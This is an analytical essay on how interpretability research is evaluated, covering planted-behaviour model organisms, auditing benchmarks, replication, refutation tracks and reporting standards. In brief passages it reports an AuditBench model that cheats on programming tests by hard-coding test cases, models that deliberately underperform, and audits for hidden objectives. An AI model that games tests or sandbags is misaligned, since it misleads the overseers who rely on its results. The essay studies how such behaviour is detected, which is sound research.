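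Planting a behaviour can also damage the model and affect how well the tools work. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Xilin Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) retrained 80 of the Pando models with a gentler method. The originals had become worse at conversation, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the untouched model's. Where retraining restored more general ability, the logit lens tended to become more useful for finding the rule. In a second collection of 19 models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Something else about the training could explain these correlations, but a tool's failure on a damaged model is weak evidence that it would fail on an undamaged one.

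Testing a tool on planted behaviours can also make it look better than it is. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a network, so planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own.

### Solve a problem, or understand the network?

In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for "pragmatic" interpretability. As Orgad and colleagues summarise it, researchers should try to solve specific problems instead of only reverse-engineering models, and learn quickly what works by using proxy tasks, which are smaller tasks that stand in for the real goal.

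In an experiment with Pando, Zhong and colleagues had an AI coding agent improve their auditing agent on the car-buying models. The coding agent tried 78 versions in about 25 hours, at a cost of around $600. The final version was 82.7% accurate, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching, a difference within the margin of error. The coding agent combined existing tools more effectively but found no new source of information about the models.

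The more ambitious aim is to understand a network completely, or nearly so. The best argument for it is that a model may have dangers nobody has found. Auditors may find a particular hidden objective, but if they find nothing, the model could still have one. When the organisers of an exercise have planted the objective, they can tell the auditors whether they found it, but nobody can do that for a real product. Even Orgad and colleagues, who favour practical tests, ask whether anyone who doesn't understand how a model makes decisions could credibly say that it can't deceive people.

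David Bau defends curiosity-driven research on different grounds, arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. The induction heads that Potts cites support this view, since researchers described them in 2021 and 2022, before they influenced the design of Mamba, a rival to the transformer. Bau also co-authored the paper on retraining the Pando models, so he evidently sees no conflict between following curiosity and improving practical tests.

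Dan Hendrycks has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability misguided, and sceptics like him can point to the same benchmarks. Prompting beat every interpretability method at steering, and the best auditing tools in AuditBench needed only text. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Hendrycks and Hiscott among those that treat safety as the only practical goal, and making a model write about baseball does nothing for safety.

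But these results mostly concern particular tools, especially sparse autoencoders. In Pando, relevance patching still helped when the model's account of itself was false, which is the case that worries safety researchers most. AuditBench also cites a 2025 exercise in which auditors with only text access couldn't identify models that deliberately underperformed. I think the evidence justifies spending less on tools that repeatedly do worse than prompting, but it doesn't show that looking inside a network is a mistake.

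### Useful but false, true but useless

A false explanation of a network can still help people change what the network does. In the same way, people once blamed malaria on bad air from swamps, and draining the swamps helped because it removed the mosquitoes. Makelov and colleagues used a patch to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the patch worked by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use. An engineer who wanted the model to answer "Rome" would be satisfied, even if the claim that the patched layer stores the fact were false.

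Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that successful steering can reassure researchers that a feature's label is the "ground truth". This is too strong a claim if steering is the only evidence, because an action tests only the part of an explanation that it depends on. If a researcher forces a feature to a high value and the model starts writing about baseball, the experiment shows that the feature can produce text about baseball, but the model may use the feature for something else at ordinary values. Jørgensen and Hansen have better evidence than this, because they chose each label from posts that naturally activated the feature and then checked that steering produced the same topic.

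Orgad and colleagues partly guard against false explanations by including faithfulness among their criteria. They also want an intervention to leave unrelated behaviour unchanged and to work in other settings. These requirements would rule out many successes that are due to luck, but faithfulness is difficult to test, and judging explanations by their practical use had seemed to avoid that difficulty.

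True explanations can also fail to help. On Pando's hardest rules, which use four facts, relevance patching raised the agent's score for naming the right facts from 34.0% to 56.7%, but its prediction accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. The agent had identified more of the facts the model used but still hadn't worked out the exact cut-offs, so prediction accuracy alone would miss most of what it had learned.

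The result also depends on who uses the explanation. One AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output format of programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator, Claude Haiku, kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have discovered the cheating with the same features.

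How useful an explanation is also depends on how well the alternatives work. In AxBench, prompting's average steering score rose from 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for sparse autoencoders stayed at about 0.16. If models keep getting better at following instructions, an explanation could lose its practical advantage even if it remains just as true.

### Would this standard help academics?

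A practical standard would give students a clear sign of success, because they could test whether a steering method beats a prompt. The tests can also be cheap. A university-led team created AxBench, whose training examples cost less than $0.00006 each to generate, or less than a cent per concept. Jørgensen and Hansen, at the Technical University of Denmark, could run their whole experiment for most forums within 24 hours on a single server with H100 processors. A practical standard would also make negative results more valuable, because it is useful to know that a method does worse than a simple prompt even if nobody understands why.

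Other parts of the standard favour companies. The checklist asks for large models, and a full run of AuditBench involves

$$56 \times 13 \times 16 = 11{,}648$$

investigations of a 70-billion-parameter model, with up to 25,000 tokens from the investigator in each. Its makers also released versions based on a 14-billion-parameter model, which makes smaller studies feasible. But a university group usually can't search a commercial model's training data, one of the tools that Anthropic found most useful, or show that an explanation changed how a company trained its product.

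Academics may be better placed to study other uses. Wang and colleagues, all at Northeastern University, trained models with planted medical biases, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, and tested whether an AI agent could find them. To learn whether such findings help doctors, researchers would have to compare doctors' decisions with and without them. Orgad and colleagues consider such studies essential because earlier research suggests that explanations don't reliably improve people's performance. A university with a teaching hospital could run this kind of study without access to the largest models.

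## How could researchers agree on criteria and enforce them?

Researchers have been asking one another for clearer standards for about ten years. In 2016 Lipton asked them to state which definition of interpretability they meant, and in 2018 Adebayo and colleagues gave them a test that takes little effort to run, though many still skip it. New proposals will probably have little effect too unless someone works out why the old ones had so little.

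### Why earlier calls had little effect

In *Position*, an ICML conference paper, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 617 recent ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS papers on explaining machine-learning models. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. Based on its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what they meant by interpretability or explainability. 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and only 11% included a study with human users.

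The team checked 25 of Gemini's answers by hand and agreed with 22. With a sample this small, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 30%, so the two 11% figures are very rough. The finding that most papers propose new methods is much more reliable.

According to Moshkovitz and colleagues, the earlier calls failed, even though researchers knew about the problem, because the field had developed its methods before deciding what they were for. Nobody can choose a suitable test for an explanation that has no stated purpose. Methods also came before theory in the rest of deep learning, but researchers there could see accuracy rising on shared tests. Interpretability has no such measure of progress, so Moshkovitz and colleagues expect further methods to add to the confusion.

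Their survey is better evidence of what researchers do than of why they do it. It covers too short a period to show whether practice had improved since the earlier calls. Incentives would also explain the results, because researchers can publish a new method even if they ignore position papers. Moshkovitz and colleagues partly recognise this, since they want reviewers to count a well-defined problem or a good evaluation as a contribution.

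They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either assumed faithfulness or not evaluated it. Eighteen had chosen a method partly because it was easy to use or well documented, while ten mentioned rigorous research behind it. Even so, 26 of the 34 found the explanations moderately or significantly helpful. People who like these tools may have been more willing to answer, and most respondents had used methods that score the importance of each input, so the survey provides little evidence about circuits.

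The paper ends with a checklist for authors and reviewers:

1. Does the paper define precisely what it is trying to explain, and for whom?
2. Could an experiment refute its main claim?
3. Does it test faithfulness in a way that suits the claim?
4. Does it describe a concrete use?
5. Does it test the explanation in that setting, with the people who would use it?

The indirect-object paper by Wang and colleagues does well on the second and third questions and badly on the last two. That doesn't necessarily count against it, because Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticize methods that promise to help someone, and largely exempt research aimed at scientific understanding. They also accept that a single paper may not satisfy all five points. Reviewers therefore still have to decide which questions apply, and authors can avoid the last two by presenting their work as basic science.

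### Reviewing that continues after publication

Lan and colleagues think researchers already do a lot of useful checking, but leave it where others can't find it. They mention a researcher who retested the indirect-object circuit with causal scrubbing and reported the result in a comment on the forum LessWrong, where someone who reads only the paper wouldn't see it. The circuit recovered only fractions of the original logit difference, a much worse result than the published 87%.

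They propose a public website for such results. A researcher could upload a failed replication or a partial result with its code, and others could comment on a single graph or continue the experiment. Each claim would link to the evidence and assumptions behind it. If someone refuted an assumption, the site would alert everyone following the claims that depended on it.

The guidelines would come from these discussions. If several discussions showed that one test keeps exposing bad circuits, someone could open a page proposing that everyone run it, and others could add evidence for or against the rule. Professional auditors could consult the page, and the community could revise it whenever the evidence changed.

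Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an imagined model that reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks. A study claims to have located the components responsible. The auditors reproduce its main results and find nothing wrong with its prompts or baselines, but they notice that it measured only the probability of the word "urgent". That probability can rise without changing the model's decision. Suppose a patch raises it from 0.2 to 0.3 and also raises the probability of "not urgent" from 0.4 to 0.6, by taking probability away from unrelated words. "Not urgent" is still twice as likely as "urgent", so the logit difference between them is the same and the patch hasn't affected the decision. In the imagined audit, several supposedly important components fail in this way, and the auditors reject the study's central claim.

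A careful conference reviewer could have found the same fault, but with the website, the next reviewer would know to look for it. The website needs many active users before it is worth visiting, and it had none when Lan and colleagues proposed it. The closest existing project they describe is ARBOR, run by Bau Lab, where people post questions about reasoning models and share unfinished experiments. ARBOR is mainly for finding collaborators, so we can't tell from it whether researchers would do unpaid checking.

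### A conference track for refutations

The main machine-learning conferences have no editors who can retract a paper or attach a correction, so an error usually stays in the record unless the paper's authors choose to act. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed that these conferences open a "Refutations and Critiques" track, because academics get more credit for conference papers than for comments on a website.

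In one of their examples, a paper in *Nature* and two prominent NeurIPS papers reported that networks trained to keep track of their own position developed representations like those in mammalian brains. Schaeffer and others later argued that the researchers had built in these patterns, intentionally or not, through subtle design choices. Critics often struggle to reach the original audience. A critique of a well-known paper on adversarial examples, published in the online journal *Distill*, received about 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised.

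Under the proposal, reviewers would judge a critique by the strength of its evidence and the importance of the claim it challenges. The criticised authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. Schaeffer and colleagues want a separate track because ordinary reviewers often either don't care about the earlier work or have a connection to the people who did it. They point out that NeurIPS created a track for datasets and benchmarks because its usual criteria undervalued that kind of research.

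The track could attract petty attacks and mistaken refutations. The right to reply should help with both, but it adds work for conferences already short of reviewers. Schaeffer and colleagues say that important critiques sometimes get into the main conference, so the track would matter most for solid but less spectacular corrections.

A refutation also needs a definite claim to refute. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who complained that the makers of the privacy method InstaHide never defined "private", so nobody could prove that an attack had broken it. If an interpretability paper claimed that a feature "represents deception" without specifying when the feature should activate or what changing it should do, nobody could refute that claim either. A refutations track would therefore work much better if papers first had to state their claims precisely.

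### Five measurements for each explanation

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report results on five dimensions, including any that make the explanation look bad:

- attribution faithfulness, or whether the importance a method assigns to a part matches the effect of changing that part;
- completeness, or how much of the behaviour the explanation covers;
- stability when the random starting values, settings or wording of the prompts change;
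- causal validity, or whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour;
- human interpretability, or whether the explanation helps people predict or repair the model.

They offer formulas for each. For a set of parts $S$ and a measure of performance $M$, two of the causal scores are

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{model without } S)}{M(\text{model})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(S \text{ alone})}{M(\text{model})}.$$

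The whole indirect-object circuit has a sufficiency of 87%. Its three name mover heads have a necessity of only 5%, because backup heads take over when those three are removed. Someone who saw only the 5% would conclude that the name movers hardly matter, so the score needs an explanation.

The names also cause confusion. Barez and colleagues use "sufficiency" for the comparison that Wang and colleagues called "faithfulness", and the two groups use "completeness" for different things. Authors who agreed to report "completeness" without a formula could report different quantities.

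The full set of measurements can also require a lot of computation. To test stability, researchers have to repeat the training with several sets of random starting values. Five runs of the single-layer transcoder described earlier would take about 15 hours on one processor, which many groups could manage, but five runs of the first Gemma Scope project would need at least as much computation as training GPT-3.

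Studies with people can cost more than expected because they require many predictions. If an explanation raises how often people correctly predict a model's behavior from 60% to 70%, researchers need about 350 predictions with the explanation and 350 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They need even more if each participant makes several predictions. Barez and colleagues describe their framework as a starting point. They admit that a full evaluation may be too expensive for large studies and that the thresholds for success may be arbitrary.

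### Organised replication

Researchers can run a replication without a new website or conference track, but they need funding. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to repeat Anthropic's main results on sparse autoencoders using open tools for Llama 3.1. They extracted features and steered the model with them, but urged great caution about the larger claims about understanding and controlling models. Like any test on a substitute for a closed model, their replication can't show that Anthropic was wrong about Claude.

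Second Look Research is trying to make replication routine. The group aims to produce open-source replications of research on AI safety and interpretability, and it ran a fellowship for this in summer 2026. *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab*, an announcement of that year's programmes at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, advertised both the fellowship and a position for a full-time cofounder, so the group is evidently at an early stage.

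Second Look reports that Google's experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning also held for GPT-5.5, which is more capable than the models Google tested. The results it has highlighted are mostly about what models do and write, and they don't show how often published circuits can be replicated.

Replication can be quick and cheap. One early estimate was that a junior researcher could check how solid a paper's results are in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team would cost about $200,000 a year. That estimate is probably too low for difficult papers, since published code is often incomplete and writing up a replication can take longer than running it. A replication may also fail because the replicators missed an unwritten detail, so they have to contact the original authors before calling a result false.

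The four proposals put the burden on different people.

| Proposal | Who does the work | Who would pay | What a researcher gains | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reviewing website | Volunteers, with help from AI agents | No funder named | A public record of reviews and small results | No users when proposed |
| Refutations track | Critics, the original authors and conference reviewers | Critics' employers; reviewers work unpaid | A conference publication | Proposed, with a sample paper |
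| Five-dimension reporting | The authors of each paper | Their own grants | Results that others can compare | Recommended in a survey |
| Organised replication | Fellows and students | Probably donors | Training and a first research project | Under way on a small scale |

The refutations track offers the reward academics value most. Replication is the only one of the four that a small group can start without persuading everyone else to join.

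### How biology and medicine did it

Lan and colleagues cite reporting rules in biology and medicine as evidence that shared guidelines can work. MIAME, published in 2001, lists the minimum that biologists should report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. The aim is to let other people interpret the results, repeat the analysis and compare it with others. Methodologists and clinicians together developed GRADE, a system for rating how certain medical evidence is.

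Lan and colleagues don't explain how anyone enforced these systems, or give evidence that they improved research. Journals gave MIAME force by requiring authors to deposit their data in public databases before publication. GRADE became influential because the organisations that write treatment guidelines use it to decide how strongly to recommend a treatment. In both cases, people who already controlled an important decision adopted the rules.

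Conferences could do what the journals did. It is harder to find an equivalent of the medical organisations, because few people make decisions that depend on whether a circuit is correct. MIAME is also a weaker precedent than it first appears, because biologists broadly agreed on what a microarray was supposed to measure. Interpretability researchers could copy MIAME's list of things to report, but that wouldn't give them a shared idea of what a correct explanation is.

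### What official rules require

The regulations that Lan and colleagues review do little to force agreement on criteria, because they mostly specify what an explanation should achieve, not how to test whether it does. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Lan and colleagues note that the accompanying guidance doesn't make clear how transparent that is.

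The most specific rules Lan and colleagues found concern lending. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, told lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. If a model had refused someone because of their spending, the lender had to identify the particular behaviour. By 2025 the bureau's examiners also wanted lenders to validate their methods for finding these reasons, though Lan and colleagues describe no standard test for this. A lender could name a plausible purchase that had little to do with the model's decision, and the applicant would have no way of knowing.

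Technical standards bodies have not filled this gap. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes the accuracy of explanations among its four principles for explainable AI, but it prescribes no test for it. Regulators can't require companies to pass a test that researchers haven't agreed on, so they are more likely to adopt the field's standards than to create them.

### Is it too early for standards?

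*Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) described interpretability as a field that had not settled on its objects of study or its methods. If that is still true, a standard could commit researchers to the wrong choices. For example, a committee in 2023 might reasonably have required every paper on sparse autoencoders to report reconstruction error and sparsity. Researchers would then have spent years improving two numbers that turned out to be poor guides to whether the features were useful for steering a model.

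Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the related objection that many current methods are so flawed that researchers should abandon them rather than develop foundations for them. They reply that foundations don't have to be theorems about current methods. A clear statement of what an explanation is for would still be useful even if researchers abandoned all of those methods.

Lan and colleagues answer that the rules should be minimal and open to revision, and that early drafts would at least show where people disagree. They also expect general techniques such as activation patching to last, even if particular versions don't. Waiting also makes the problem worse, because researchers keep publishing papers that nobody can compare.

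This is a good defence of minimal rules, but some of the examples given go much further. One would require researchers to show that a method recovers a known mechanism, where one exists, before they apply it to an ordinary model. That rule would have excluded exact patching, which failed on the only network in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark built with a known mechanism but did best on GPT-2 small.

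A checklist can also make a paper look more rigorous than it is, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. A paper may have a random baseline, several prompt templates and public code, and still misdescribe what an attention head does. Busy reviewers might accept it because it meets every item on the list. This danger is greatest when a rule sets a pass mark, since authors can stop once they reach it. The danger is smaller when authors only have to disclose something, because readers still have to judge what they disclose.

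### Requirements that rival camps could accept

Researchers who disagree about what makes an explanation correct could still agree to report the same basic facts:

1. The exact claim, including the model, the inputs and the level of description, with at least one result that would refute it.
2. The measure of success and the replacement values used in ablations, with the result under at least one reasonable alternative.
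3. The same measurement on a suitable control, such as a network with random parameters or a random circuit of the same size. If the paper claims a practical benefit, it should also compare the method with the simplest alternative, such as a prompt.
4. The known gaps, including inputs on which the explanation fails, parts it leaves out and any other explanations the team found that did equally well.
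5. The code, prompts and model version. If the model is closed, the paper should say which experiments outsiders can't repeat.

People could accept this list for different reasons. Someone who hopes to understand a network completely needs to know what an explanation leaves out. Someone who cares only about practical results can look at the comparison with a prompt. Researchers who think several explanations can be true at once would no longer have to be embarrassed by the alternatives, and those who want a single true account would see how far the evidence is from establishing one. None of them would have to give up their definition of correctness, because the list sets no minimum score.

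Meeting these requirements would also take little extra work or computation. Authors would mostly be writing down choices they have already made, and the controls can often reuse stored activations or run on a small sample. A university group could meet every requirement with a small model. A company reporting on a closed model would have to state which of its claims nobody else can check.

A conference could put the five items on its submission form and reject papers that leave them blank. Checking for blanks takes much less expertise than judging the answers. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop would be a sensible place to try this, since its organisers already screen submissions before review. They could make the items compulsory for a random half of the papers and compare how often reviewers of the same paper agree in each half.
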